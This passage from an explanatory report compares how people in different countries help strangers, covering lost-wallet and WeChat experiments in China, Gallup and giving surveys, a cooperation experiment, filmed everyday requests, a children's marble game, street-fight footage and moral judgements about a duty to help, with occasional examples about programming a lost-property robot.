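Some of the Chinese team answered in Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), *Reply to Tannenbaum et al*. They argued that perfect collinearity was unlikely because they had measured collectivism by province, not by city. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who reviewed the exchange in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), says this is wrong. Every wallet in a city still has the same provincial collectivism figure, so the collinearity remains.

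They also argued that a small study with limited power cannot rule out a real association. Gelman accepts this, but says they should then withdraw their claim that the findings "reveal" how collectivism explains the difference. He prefers a multilevel model, which accounts for differences between cities by treating them as variation around a common average, so it can still estimate the effect of collectivism. A reader of his blog tried such a model and reported marginal evidence of a link with collectivism for one of three outcomes.

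### Is an email a better sign of honesty?

The original authors also used the Chinese team's data to defend their choice of email. The team got the wallet back with nothing missing 88% of the time when someone at the desk had emailed the owner, and 64% of the time when nobody had, counting wallets the team never recovered as failures. Among recovered wallets that had held money, cash was missing from 5% if someone had emailed and 13% if nobody had, although this difference could be due to chance.

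An email therefore suggests that the wallet is safe. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because most of the desks never emailed. Applying the two percentages to all 496 wallets gives about 120 complete wallets from desks that emailed and about 230 from desks that did not, so the original scoring would have counted about two-thirds of the wallets that came back complete as failures.

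Yang and colleagues' replication also had a scoring problem, because only wallets with money could come back missing cash. It found that these wallets were less likely to come back complete, which seems to contradict the 2019 result. But in the original authors' simulations, the scoring imbalance alone produced a significant difference between wallets with and without money in 41% of runs, compared with the usual false-alarm rate of 5%.

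The two sides also disagreed about what people in China think a finder should do. The Chinese team ran a nationally representative survey. According to Heretical Insights, 85% of respondents said that civic honesty includes keeping the wallet safe, and 62% said that it includes contacting the owner. The original team recoded the answers and found that more than twice as many people favoured contacting the owner as favoured safekeeping. The Chinese team replied that the new coding counted anyone who endorsed both as favouring contact.

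Both descriptions could be accurate. If nearly everyone who believed in contacting the owner also believed in keeping the wallet safe, about 62% endorsed both duties and about 23% endorsed safekeeping alone. Either way, most respondents thought a finder should contact the owner, although only 27% of the desks in the experiment did so.

### A WeChat code and the fear of scams

In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) changed how finders could contact a wallet's owner. In a preliminary survey, people in China rated their likelihood of putting WeChat details on their belongings at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for an email address. The researchers then handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. Each contained keys and a shop receipt but no money, and had a sticker with a code. Scanning the code opened a WeChat page with a button for calling the owner.

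Someone contacted the owner for 59.3% of the wallets. In the 2019 experiment, the rate by email was 7%, but Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. They had no group of wallets with an email address, so they cannot say how much of the difference comes from WeChat. They also used pharmacies in place of banks and post offices, worked in two cities instead of eight, and employed students from local universities. Their sticker had an instruction to scan the code to contact the owner, whereas the business cards in the original experiment gave only an email address. In Zwirner and Raihani's British trials, a direct request more than doubled the rate at which pedestrians picked up dropped cards, so the instruction could matter as much as the app.

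The study also identified fear of a false accusation as a reason not to help. In online discussions, people in China said that a supposed owner might claim the wallet had contained a large sum and accuse the finder of stealing the money. Levine's team had come across almost the same trick with dropped letters in El Salvador. Like the fear of being sued, this worry can keep people from helping even when they fully accept a duty to do so.

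In an online experiment with about 1,000 people in China, participants were more suspicious of a wallet with no money than of one with a large amount. This difference may partly explain why money increased reporting there, alongside a dislike of feeling like a thief, which the experiment also detected. The finding cannot explain why China ranked below other countries, because Hung and colleagues measured suspicion only in China.

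They also tried to reduce the suspicion. Some stickers carried an extra message that the contact page was secure and officially accredited, but this lowered the share of finders who called from 63.4% with the plain sticker to 47.3%. Messages about civic duty or the owner's loss made no detectable difference. In a separate online experiment, a similar safety message made people less willing to return the wallet without making them less suspicious. The researchers think the reassurance drew attention to a danger that finders might otherwise have ignored.

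### Reading the ranking as a ranking of norms

Here are the results from China side by side:

| Experiment | What counted as success | Without money | With money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Email to the owner | 7% | 22% |
| Yang and colleagues | Email to the owner | 22% | 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | Team recovered the wallet | 77% | 79% |
| Hung and colleagues | Call through WeChat | 59% | Not tested |

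China Daily (2023) reported that the Chinese team had "debunked" the 2019 paper. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed, which is more accurate. Employees in China did email less often than those in most other countries, and in both experiments they were more likely to email when the wallet contained money. But their low email rate turned out not to show that they were less honest.

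The email test lacks what questionnaire researchers call scalar equivalence, because two equally conscientious employees in Zurich and Shanghai may get different scores. Comparing wallets with and without money inside one country is much safer, since the same workplace habits affect both. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) found that the country scores still help to predict economic development and government effectiveness, even after taking existing measures of social capital into account. But a measure can work reasonably well across 40 countries and still be badly wrong about one of them. In a letter that 网易 quotes, the original authors agreed that relying on a single outcome "may limit generalizability" in cross-cultural research.

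An engineer programming a hotel robot to handle lost property could misread the 2019 ranking as a measure of how much each country cares about strangers' belongings. She might then have the robot contact owners promptly in Zurich and do nothing in Shanghai, which would go against what most people in the Chinese survey said a finder should do. Despite China's low email rate, the evidence points to helping differently there, by keeping the wallet at the desk and using WeChat to reach the owner, rather than helping less.

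She might also make the subtler mistake of having the robot open every message with an assurance that it is genuine, because she has learned that people in China worry about scams. That could put off some of the people the robot is trying to reach. The ranking would not help her in Tokyo, where the pilot tests suggest that the robot should send the wallet to the nearest police booth.

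## What people in different countries say about helping strangers

Experiments with staged mishaps and lost wallets show what people did in one artificial situation, while surveys ask people what they have done and can reach far more countries. The main source is the Gallup World Poll, which the American polling company Gallup runs in more than 140 countries. Interviewers ask whether, in the past month, the respondent has "helped a stranger or someone you didn't know who needed help". They also ask whether the respondent has volunteered, given money to an organisation or voiced an opinion to a public official in that time.

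In 2024, 56% of adults worldwide said they had helped a stranger, down six percentage points from 2023. Gallup's *Global Generosity* ranks Liberia and Venezuela highest of the 144 countries it covers, with 87% each, and Japan lowest, with 21%. Bennett and Einolf found that Liberia also ranked highest in 2007 and 2008, with 84%, and Cambodia lowest, with 20%.

Other countries' figures can change quickly. In Ethiopia, the share fell from 66% to 44% in a single year of conflict, drought and high prices, and it also fell by ten points or more in 24 other countries. People's beliefs about when they should help a stranger probably don't change that fast, so their answers must also depend a good deal on their circumstances.

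### What a "yes" can mean

Respondents decide for themselves who counts as a stranger. Gallup suggests that strong community ties and mutual support may explain the high figures in Liberia and Venezuela. But community ties connect people who know each other at least slightly, so if this explanation is right, some of the "strangers" may be neighbours whose names the respondent doesn't know. Gallup suggests that an emphasis on privacy and self-reliance may explain Japan's low figure. Both explanations are guesses, since the question doesn't cover people's reasons for helping or not helping.

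The answers also depend on how often people meet someone in need. Suppose one woman meets one stranger in need during the month and has an 80% chance of helping. Another meets five and has a 30% chance of helping each. If her decisions are independent, the second woman has an 83% chance of helping at least once, so she is slightly more likely to answer "yes" even though she turns most people down.

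Bennett and Einolf found that men, people with jobs and unmarried people were more likely to report helping strangers, and suggest that these groups spend more time in public places where strangers need help. Opportunities to help could also differ between countries. Where buses break down often and few people have a working phone, people have more chances to help in a given month.

People also like to look good, so they may exaggerate how much they help strangers, and may do so more in some countries than in others. Gallup's interview methods could add to the problem. Telephone interviews are common in rich countries and face-to-face interviews in poor ones, so if people exaggerate more in one setting, it will look as if people in rich and poor countries differ in how much they help.

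Bennett and Einolf argue that the question's simplicity makes comparisons between countries more likely to be valid. It is easier to translate than a long list of favours and chores, but answers can still vary between countries depending on how many chances people have to help and how reluctant they are to boast.

### Religion and reported helping

Bennett and Einolf used the 2007 and 2008 answers of 179,961 people in 126 countries to study how religion relates to helping. People who had attended a religious service in the past week had 1.43 times the odds of reporting that they had helped a stranger, after adjustment for age, sex, income, education and several other characteristics. Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", so an increase of this size would raise a helping rate of 47%, the study's average, to about 56%.

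Religious attendance explained some of the differences between religions. Once the researchers took it into account, Protestants, Catholics and Buddhists no longer differed detectably from people with no religion, but Jews, Muslims and Orthodox Christians still reported helping strangers more. Members of religious minorities and people in religiously diverse countries also reported helping more.

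A country's religious attendance had only a small, statistically weak relationship with helping strangers. But people with no religion were more likely to report helping if they lived in a devout country. Bennett and Einolf infer that religion spreads norms of altruism even to people outside it. They also think their results are evidence against the view that religious people help only members of their own faith, because a stranger may well belong to another.

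The main difficulty is that religious people may over-report their good deeds more than others do. Bennett and Einolf discuss a 2012 critique by Galen, who argued that they do, and that the link between religion and helping is clearer in surveys than in experiments. A small amount of exaggeration could produce Bennett and Einolf's result. If 47% of both attenders and non-attenders had helped, and non-attenders answered truthfully, about one in six of the attenders who had not helped would have to say that they had. Attenders might also meet more people in need, for instance if beggars wait outside places of worship.

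### Two ways to rank generosity

The Charities Aid Foundation began publishing its World Giving Index in 2009, combining survey questions on whether people had helped a stranger, given money or volunteered in the past month. In 2023, the United Kingdom came third out of 142 countries for giving money, 58th for volunteering and 112th for helping a stranger, as Fox reported in *UK ranks among top three for donating money*. It came 17th overall. Someone could therefore use the same survey to argue that the British were unusually generous or unusually unhelpful.

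Indonesia topped the 2023 index for the sixth year in a row. Gallup's 2024 figures suggest that this was due to giving money and volunteering, since Indonesia had the highest rates in the world for both (89% and 65%). Even if Indonesians had helped strangers at only the world average rate, the mean of their three figures would have been 70%, compared with 38% for the world. Indonesia could therefore lead the index without being especially helpful to strangers.

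The Charities Aid Foundation (2026) has since replaced the index with the World Giving Report, which covered 101 countries in 2025 and 105 in 2026. The old index counted how many people gave, while the new one ranks countries by the share of income that people donate. By this measure, Indonesia came 21st in 2025 with 1.55%, according to Seasia's *World Giving 2025 Report*, and Nigeria came first with 2.83%. Because the measure changed, Indonesia's new rank does not necessarily mean that Indonesians had become less generous.

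Countries can differ widely in how many people give to charity but donate a similar share of income. Euronews' *Europe's most charitable countries* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of people in Ireland gave to charity in 2025, compared with 27% in Romania. Yet donations averaged around 0.4% of income in both countries.

For the 2026 report, the foundation surveyed 60,443 people in January and February about their giving in 2025. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report 2026* (2026) gives these main figures:

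- 61% of people donated money, down from 64% in 2024.
- The average donation was 1% of income, with 1.6% in Africa and 0.6% in Europe.
- Nigeria again came first, with 2.8%, and the ten most generous countries were all in Africa and Asia.

The ranking measures donations, including money given directly to someone in need, such as coins handed to a beggar. It doesn't count other help given in person, such as helping someone across the road.

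### A cooperation experiment in 125 countries

Surveys can also include a decision with money at stake. In *Homo cooperans*, Falk, Boneva and colleagues (2026) used the 2021/2022 Gallup World Poll to run the same experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. They matched each participant with a stranger from the same country. Each could take $100, or cooperate by taking only $70, with the sums adjusted for local purchasing power. If both cooperated, the researchers would also donate $400 to fight global warming.

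Worldwide, 69% of participants cooperated. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, an earlier working paper based on about half the participants, the same four economists found rates from 28% in Egypt to 91–92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025). The rate was above 50% in all but four countries. The variation between countries was about four times what chance alone would produce.

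On average, participants guessed that 47% of people in their country would cooperate, far fewer than actually did. People underestimated their compatriots in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86.0% cooperated but the average guess was 47.6%, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026). In Bicchieri's terms, these guesses are empirical expectations. An engineer who set a robot's default by asking Germans how their compatriots behave could badly underestimate how cooperative Germans are.

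Such low expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem. This raised the group's expectations and its rate of cooperation, though SAFE's *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026) describes the change in cooperation as modest.

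### How the experiment differs from helping a stranger

Van Lange and Bergmann's *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* defines cooperation broadly enough to include everyday help, which usually benefits the other person more than it burdens the helper. But someone who picks up a man's papers helps him directly. In the experiment, the matched stranger gains no money from a participant's cooperation, because the donation goes to a climate charity. A participant who keeps the $100 may care a lot about strangers but little about that cause.

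Cooperation also works only if the other person joins in, whereas one bystander can pick up the papers alone. At the expected cooperation rate of 47%, giving up $30 produces an average donation of $188. At the true rate of 69%, the average would be $276. Some participants may have kept the money because they thought giving it up would probably achieve nothing.

Participants also had little money at stake. In 114 countries their decisions could lead to real payments, but the researchers planned to pay only a tenth of participants in one randomly chosen country, which turned out to be Togo. Each participant therefore had about one chance in 1,140 of being paid, and cooperating cost less than three cents on average. In the other 11 countries, including Japan and Malawi, the choice was hypothetical.

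Still, the results are related to some behaviour outside the experiment. Andre and colleagues found that countries with more cooperation also had more blood donations and higher COVID-19 vaccination rates, both of which can help strangers. But the country scores did not correlate with an index that other researchers had built from decades of earlier cooperation experiments. Andre and colleagues attribute this to the mix of methods and samples behind that index.

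A country's rank can change greatly depending on the measure used. Egypt had the lowest cooperation rate in the experiment and the lowest volunteering rate in Gallup's 2024 poll, at 4%. Yet it ranked second in the 2025 World Giving Report, with donations of 2.45% of income.

### Surveys beside the street experiments

Liberia, Venezuela and Japan, the countries at the two ends of Gallup's list for helping strangers, had no city in Levine's ranking. Donations allow a rougher comparison. This table sets the city ranks beside the 2025 ranking by share of income donated:

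| Country | City and its rank out of 23 | Donation rank out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, 1 | Outside the top 25 |
| Malawi | Lilongwe, 3 | 10 |
| India | Kolkata, 4 | Joint 7 |
| China | Shanghai, 8 | Joint 3 |
| Thailand | Bangkok, 17 | Outside the top 25 |
| United States | New York, 22 | Outside the top 25 |
| Malaysia | Kuala Lumpur, 23 | Outside the top 25 |

Brazil is the clear exception. In 2025, 59% of Brazilians donated, slightly below the world figure of 61%, according to IDIS's *Global generosity ranking reveals factors that drive giving across different countries*. The other six countries fit fairly well. Austria and Denmark do not fit, because Vienna and Copenhagen were among the more helpful cities but neither country is in the top 25 for donations.

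Wealth may explain much of the agreement between the two rankings. People in poorer cities tended to help more in Levine's experiments, and people in poorer regions tend to donate a larger share of their income. The rankings could therefore be similar even if helping strangers and giving money had little else in common. The comparison is also between a single city in the 1990s and a whole country some 30 years later.

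Cooperation was higher in richer countries, the opposite of the pattern for helping in the street experiments. Andre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's cooperation rate and the logarithm of its income per head. Cooperation was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 56%, although Lilongwe came third in the street experiments. Cooperation was also higher in countries that scored as more individualist on an extension of Hofstede's scale, but individualism did not reliably predict helping in the cities. A robot maker who used the cooperation study to decide where a robot should help more readily could reach nearly the opposite conclusion from one who used the street experiments.

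Survey answers about other people may be more useful than answers about one's own good deeds. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, compared surveys with the rates at which employees reported lost wallets in 40 countries. Measures of general trust and morality were among the strongest predictors of those rates. A respondent who says that most people can be trusted isn't praising herself, so she has less reason to exaggerate. In the cooperation study, too, countries where people expected more cooperation generally had more of it. People's expectations of strangers can therefore help to rank countries, even though they were too low nearly everywhere in that study.

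## Small requests, children's helping and street conflicts: where countries differ little

Some countries rank far above others in helpfulness, but each ranking relies on only a few kinds of help, such as returning a dropped pen or giving to charity. Other researchers have filmed people passing things to each other at home, children playing a game, and bystanders at street fights, and found that people helped at similar rates in very different places. The differences may have been small because it was obvious in nearly all of these situations that somebody had a problem.

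### Passing the knife in eight languages

In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) analysed 41 hours of video of people cooking, eating, doing housework or just talking. The 363 people in the recordings were relatives, friends and neighbours, and each group spoke one of eight languages. Nobody gave them a task, and the researcher was usually not there. The team counted 1,100 cases in which one adult signalled a need for immediate help, for instance by asking for a knife.

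The team also counted cases where someone helped without being asked, such as when a woman strains to reach a light switch and a friend flicks it for her.

On average, someone signalled a need every 2 minutes and 17 seconds. This happened about every 1.7 minutes when people were busy with a task such as cooking, and every 7.7 minutes when they were only talking. Once the researchers accounted for the activity, language made no detectable difference to how often people sought help.

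In 950 cases, the other person clearly helped, refused or ignored the request. People helped in 752 of them (79.2%), refused in 90 (9.5%) and ignored the request in 108 (11.4%). The pattern was the same whether or not the people were related. These are the figures for each language:

| Language | Requests | Average gap between requests | Refusals | Refusals with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha'palaa (Ecuador) | 126 | 4 min 24 s | 7 (6%) | 6 |
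| English (UK and US) | 163 | 3 min 4 s | 10 (6%) | 7 |
| Italian | 157 | 1 min 19 s | 13 (8%) | 10 |
| Lao | 117 | 1 min 25 s | 12 (10%) | 10 |
| Murrinhpatha (Australia) | 75 | 2 min 48 s | 6 (8%) | 6 |
| Polish | 173 | 2 min 40 s | 19 (11%) | 12 |
| Russian | 144 | 1 min 22 s | 13 (9%) | 9 |
| Siwu (Ghana) | 145 | 1 min 14 s | 10 (7%) | 7 |

The percentages are slightly too low because they are shares of all requests, including the 150 whose outcome did not clearly fit one of the three kinds. Even so, they stay between 6% and 11%.

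How often people ignored requests varied more. *Study shows humans around the world like to help* (University of Sydney, 2023) reports that speakers of Murrinhpatha, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, ignored 26% of requests. They refused about as often as everyone else, so they must have helped a little under two-thirds of the time. The linguist Joe Blythe, who made most of the Murrinhpatha recordings, suspects that people ignore requests to cope with "humbug", the local word for persistent demands for goods and favours.

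The kind of request may matter as well. Blythe reports in *Recruitments in Murrinhpatha and the preference organization of their possible responses* that he and a colleague filmed mostly at picnics in the bush, where many requests were for tobacco or involved making tea. Since a cigarette can't be returned the way a borrowed knife can, Polish families might also ignore more requests if more of them were for cigarettes.

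People gave a reason in 67 of the 90 refusals (74%), such as being busy or having too little left, but in only 4% of the cases where they helped. They rarely said "no", and most refusals consisted only of the reason. There were exceptions, like the Italian who told someone to get his own knife. People tend to explain themselves when they depart from what others expect, so Rossi and colleagues infer that people everywhere expect one another to help with small things.

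The excuses people gave when they refused are better evidence of a norm than a high helping rate would be. If helping were only a custom in Bicchieri's sense, like opening an umbrella in the rain, people would have little reason to excuse themselves for not doing it. The researchers did not ask anyone what they expected, but the excuses suggest that the people who refused thought they owed an explanation.

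The similarity in refusal rates is uncertain because refusals were so rare. If speakers of one language refused 12% of requests and speakers of another 6%, the samples would probably be too small to show the difference. Each researcher also coded the videos in his or her own language. In a test on some of the English recordings, the coders agreed on the type of response only about two-thirds of the time, so the team narrowed the instructions and recoded all the responses.

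### A closed box and spilled marbles

In the home videos, people asked for different things in different places. Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) avoided this difference in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* by giving 336 children aged 4 to 9 the same game. The children were from a German town and five rural communities in Africa and South America: Kikuyu farmers and Samburu herders in Kenya, Quechua farmers in Bolivia, the Wichí in Argentina and the Hai//om in Namibia. The last two are settled groups with a foraging tradition.

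One child watched from a few metres away while another of the same age and sex took marbles out of a box, rolled them along a track and put them into a second box. The researchers arranged two kinds of problem. In one, the player did not know how to open a closed box, but the watching child had already learned how. In the other, the player caught the marbles in a cup or paper bag with a hidden gap in the bottom, and they spilled on the floor.

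The watching child could help with either problem by acting or speaking. She could open the box or explain how it worked, and she could pick up marbles or point out where they had rolled. The player could easily gather the marbles alone but needed help with the box.

This table gives the estimated probability that a child helped, averaged over ages 4 to 9. The last three columns divide the help with the box by type:

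| Group | Marbles: any help | Box: any help | Box: doing only | Box: telling only | Box: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hai//om | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Wichí | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Samburu | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Kikuyu | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

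Children in every group helped more with the box than with the marbles. The groups also differed less on the box, with a range of 13 percentage points compared with 31 for the marbles.

This narrowing is partly arithmetic, because percentages can't differ much between groups when nearly everyone helps. Odds ratios are less sensitive to this limit, and they narrow less. Quechua children's odds of helping were 3.9 times those of Kikuyu children for the marbles and 2.4 times for the box. Without the Kikuyu, the largest ratios are 2.0 for the marbles and 1.7 for the box, so there is hardly any narrowing. But the percentages matter more to a child stuck with a closed box, who had at least a 75% chance of getting help in every group.

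Children's helping also changed with age in similar ways across the groups. Nine-year-olds were about as likely as four-year-olds to help with the box, but in every group they were 20 to 27 percentage points less likely to help with the marbles. Older children seem to have recognized when a partner could manage alone.

How much a society expects of its children did not predict how much they helped in the game. Quechua and Kikuyu children both grow up on small farms and do a large share of the chores, but they were at opposite ends of the table. The Kikuyu and the Samburu both live in Kenya, but their helping rates for the marbles were 16 points apart, about half the full range. A single helping default for Kenya would miss that difference.

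### How often people help and how they do it

Cultures differed most clearly in how children helped. German children explained the box while also trying to open it 34% of the time, compared with at most 12% in any other group. Overall, they tried to open the box in about 75% of cases, much like the Hai//om and Quechua children, but they gave instructions in about 45% of cases, compared with 18% to 31% elsewhere.

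Zeidler and colleagues had expected the German children to talk more, because German parents tend to explain in detail while they demonstrate something, whereas children in the other communities learn mostly by watching and joining in. The researchers think children help in the way adults have helped them. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how each child's parents taught, and the groups differed in many other ways, including how often the children went to school. Kikuyu children, who attended on most school days, were the most likely to give instructions without acting, but they rarely combined the two.

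Adults in the home videos differed in a similar way. People who agreed to help usually did so without speaking, but English and Italian speakers were more likely to say something like "sure" first. Rossi and colleagues link this to how people ask. English and Italian speakers often use a question, such as "Can you bring me a knife?", which invites a spoken answer, while someone told "Bring me a knife" can respond by simply bringing it. *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and Enfield, 2018) also reports that English and Italian speakers expressed gratitude slightly more often.

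A robot could therefore help as often as local people do and still help in a way they find odd. For example, it might explain every step of opening a jar to someone who expected it to open the jar and hand it back. These studies can't show which way of helping a robot should use, because they recorded how people gave help and not how they wanted to receive it.

### Street fights on camera

Passing a knife takes almost no effort, but stepping into a fight can get the helper hurt. Camera operators in the centres of Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town recorded any aggression they saw in public, from heated arguments to serious violence. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues started with 1,225 of these clips and kept 219 that showed a conflict clearly from an early stage, before any police or paramedics arrived.

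The team counted people as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict by gesturing, touching someone soothingly, blocking the way or pulling an aggressor back. Consoling or treating a victim counted too. At least one person intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average 3.76 people did.

Earlier estimates were lower and varied widely. Philpot and colleagues cite Felson and Steadman (1983), who found that bystanders tried to mediate in only 10.8% of incidents in official assault records, and Heinskou and Liebst (2017), who found intervention in 73.8% of public assaults in police files. Observers in bars recorded calming interventions in about 26% to 40% of assaults. Written records and observers can easily miss gestures such as a hand on someone's shoulder, so the method may account for much of the gap.

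The researchers included Cape Town because people there feel much less safe in public, which could have made bystanders more afraid to step in or more convinced that the victim needed their help. Adjusted for the length of the conflict, the odds of intervention were 0.61 times as high in Amsterdam as in Cape Town and 1.59 times as high in Lancaster as in Cape Town, but neither difference was statistically significant. The team calculated that the data were about 17 times more probable if the country made no difference than if it did.

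That is some evidence of similarity, but only 20 of the 219 clips had no intervener, so the estimates for each city are rough. If the true rate in Cape Town was 91%, the study's 95% intervals would allow rates from 66% to 95% in Amsterdam and from 84% to 98% in Lancaster. The factor of 17 does not rule out a modest difference either, because it compares a model with no difference to one that also allows for very large differences.

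The footage came from nightlife and business districts, where many bystanders may have been drinking. None came from the townships around Cape Town, which have much more public crime. The videos had no sound, so the team could not hear anyone shout "calm down", and the true rate of intervention may be even higher. But the team counted a conflict as having an intervention even if a bystander made only one calming gesture.

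The main problem with using this figure as evidence about helping strangers is that Philpot and colleagues counted everyone present as a bystander except the two people who began the conflict. Some of those who stepped in were probably friends of one of them, and other research the team cites has found that people are more likely to help members of their own group. The 91% figure is therefore the chance that anyone intervened, which may be well above the chance that a stranger did.

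### The bystander effect

The result seems to contradict the bystander effect, one of the best-known findings in psychology, in which a person is less likely to help when others are present. John Darley and Bibb Latané began studying the effect after a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. Later research has questioned that account. Darley and Latané found the effect by staging emergencies with different numbers of witnesses. They explained that responsibility spreads across the group, so each person feels less of it.

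The bystander effect concerns the chance that a particular person helps, while Philpot and colleagues measured the chance that anyone does. Suppose a woman would help 75% of the time if she were alone, but in a group of four, she and the others would each help only 40% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 87%, so the victim is more likely to get help from the group even though each person in it is less likely to help.

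The street conflicts had an average of 16 bystanders. If each person in a crowd of that size had a 14% chance of intervening, independently of the others, somebody would intervene 91% of the time. In fact, about 23 people intervened for every 100 bystanders. Most victims got help, although most bystanders did not intervene, as the bystander effect would suggest. Lancaster University's *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes* quotes Philpot as saying that a crowd may make each person less likely to help but provides "a larger pool" of potential helpers.

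Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. At that rate, ten more people would raise the chance of help from 80% to 91%. If each person had a 14% chance of stepping in regardless of crowd size, each extra bystander would raise the odds by at least 16%. The smaller increase could be a sign of the bystander effect, but the study's margin of error includes 16%, and large crowds may gather at different kinds of fights. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether individuals held back in larger crowds.

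The original experiments also differed from a busy street at night. Participants were usually with at most a handful of other people, often actors told not to help, and the emergencies were rarely dangerous. Fischer and colleagues (2011) pooled the results of many such experiments and found a weaker bystander effect when the situation looked dangerous. Philpot and colleagues suggest that the three cities had similar rates because any sign of danger makes people realize they need to act.

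### Does a clear need narrow the differences?

The same idea could explain much of the evidence: people help at similar rates everywhere when they can see that someone needs help, and cultures differ mainly in what people do when they aren't sure. Niiya and colleagues found this pattern in Japan and the United States, and the children's results suggest it too. These two studies are the most useful because each compared responses to different levels of need. The home videos and street footage include no comparison with less obvious needs, so they show only that rates can be similar when the need is obvious.

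However, Niiya and colleagues varied how clear it was that a stranger needed help, while the marble game study varied how serious the need was. Everyone could see the marbles on the floor, but the player could cope alone in some cases and not in others. When a man drops his pen and walks on, his need may be neither clear nor serious.

Familiarity could also explain the small differences. Everyone in the home videos knew the person asking, and many of the children probably knew their partners, since the researchers recruited them through local schools. A relative or classmate can return a favour and will remember a refusal. Rossi and colleagues contrast their results with experiments in which people share money, often a day's wages or more, with anonymous partners. Cultures differ strikingly in those experiments. But passing a knife is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving away a day's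 wages, so the contrast cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of the size of the sacrifice.

Levine's street experiments found large differences between cities in minor favours, which are harder to reconcile with the idea. A limping man struggling to pick up his magazines plainly needs help, yet New Yorkers helped him less than a third as often as people in some other cities. Some may have doubted that he needed help because they thought he was faking. But if a low helping rate always counts as a sign that people doubted the need, no result could count against the explanation.

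Researchers could avoid this circularity by asking passers-by afterwards whether they thought the man needed help. They would have to stage the same mishap in many countries, with the need obvious in some trials and doubtful in others. They would also have to account for laws in some countries that require people to help in an emergency.

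## Whether helping is a duty or a choice: moral judgements and rescue laws

Some people regard helping a stranger as a duty, while others regard it as a kindness that each person may give or withhold. The law also varies, and a passer-by who ignores a dying person commits a crime in Germany and France but breaks no law in most of the United States. A country's laws are a poor guide to its people's moral views, however, because Americans also tend to believe in a duty to save a stranger's life.

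### Moral judgements in India and the United States

Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990), in *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, asked 400 Indian and American adults and children to judge hypothetical people who had failed to help someone whose need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. A third of the participants judged parents who had failed to help their own child, a third people who had failed to help a best friend, and a third people who had failed to help a stranger.

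The researchers wanted to know whether participants saw each failure to help as a moral matter or as the person's own decision. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011) explains that psychologists often call a rule moral if it concerns harm, rights or justice and people think it would hold even if an authority said otherwise. A school's rule about hanging up coats is a convention because the school could drop it.

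This table shows which group tended to see the failure to help in moral terms:

| Need | Parent and child | Best friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | Both | Both | Both |
| Moderately serious | Both | Indians only | Indians only |
| Minor | Indians only | Indians only | Indians only |

The Indian and American groups agreed about helping strangers only when a life was at stake. Both would probably think it wrong to walk past a man having a heart attack in a lobby. If he had only dropped his papers, Indians would still tend to think it wrong, but Americans would tend to see helping as the passer-by's choice.

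Each comparison used a fairly small sample. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 67 people in each country judged the failures to help a stranger, and some were children. The answers are also what Bicchieri calls personal normative beliefs, which may not match what people do. The answers do fit Levine's finding that people in Kolkata helped more than New Yorkers, but Kolkata was also much poorer.

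### How far the duty extends

Even a broad sense of duty has limits. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a study by Jonathan Baron and Joan Miller (2000), who asked Indian and American college students about donating bone marrow. The Indians were more willing to donate overall, but students in both countries were less willing when the recipient was farther away. Their willingness also depended on how closely the recipient was connected to them.

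A strong duty to friends can also come at a stranger's expense. Sachdeva and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Miller in which a man can deliver the rings to his best friend's wedding only by stealing a train ticket from the coat pocket of someone who is presumably a stranger. Among Indian adults, 91% said he should take it, compared with 46% of Americans. The Indians were no less likely to call stealing wrong in general, but they gave more weight to the friend.

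*How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2022), a later study, included more countries. Its 1,140 participants, both children and adults, judged whether parents, friends and strangers had to help someone in need. Younger children in all five societies generally thought everyone did. Older children and adults usually thought parents had the strongest obligation and strangers the weakest, though the size of this difference varied between cultures. Participants in India, Japan and Uganda had a broader sense of obligation than those in Germany and the United States.

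This supports the 1990 result for India. But collectivism is a doubtful explanation for the pattern, since Japan and the United States score almost the same on the newer index of individualism.

American adults may recognise little duty to help outside the most serious cases. In *Does Distance Matter*, a study of American adults and children aged 5 to 9, adults tended to think that bystanders generally have no obligation to help. Younger children were far more likely to think they do, and physical distance affected their judgements less. Children therefore seem to start out believing in a broad duty to help and narrow it as they grow up, and American children may narrow it further than Indian children do.

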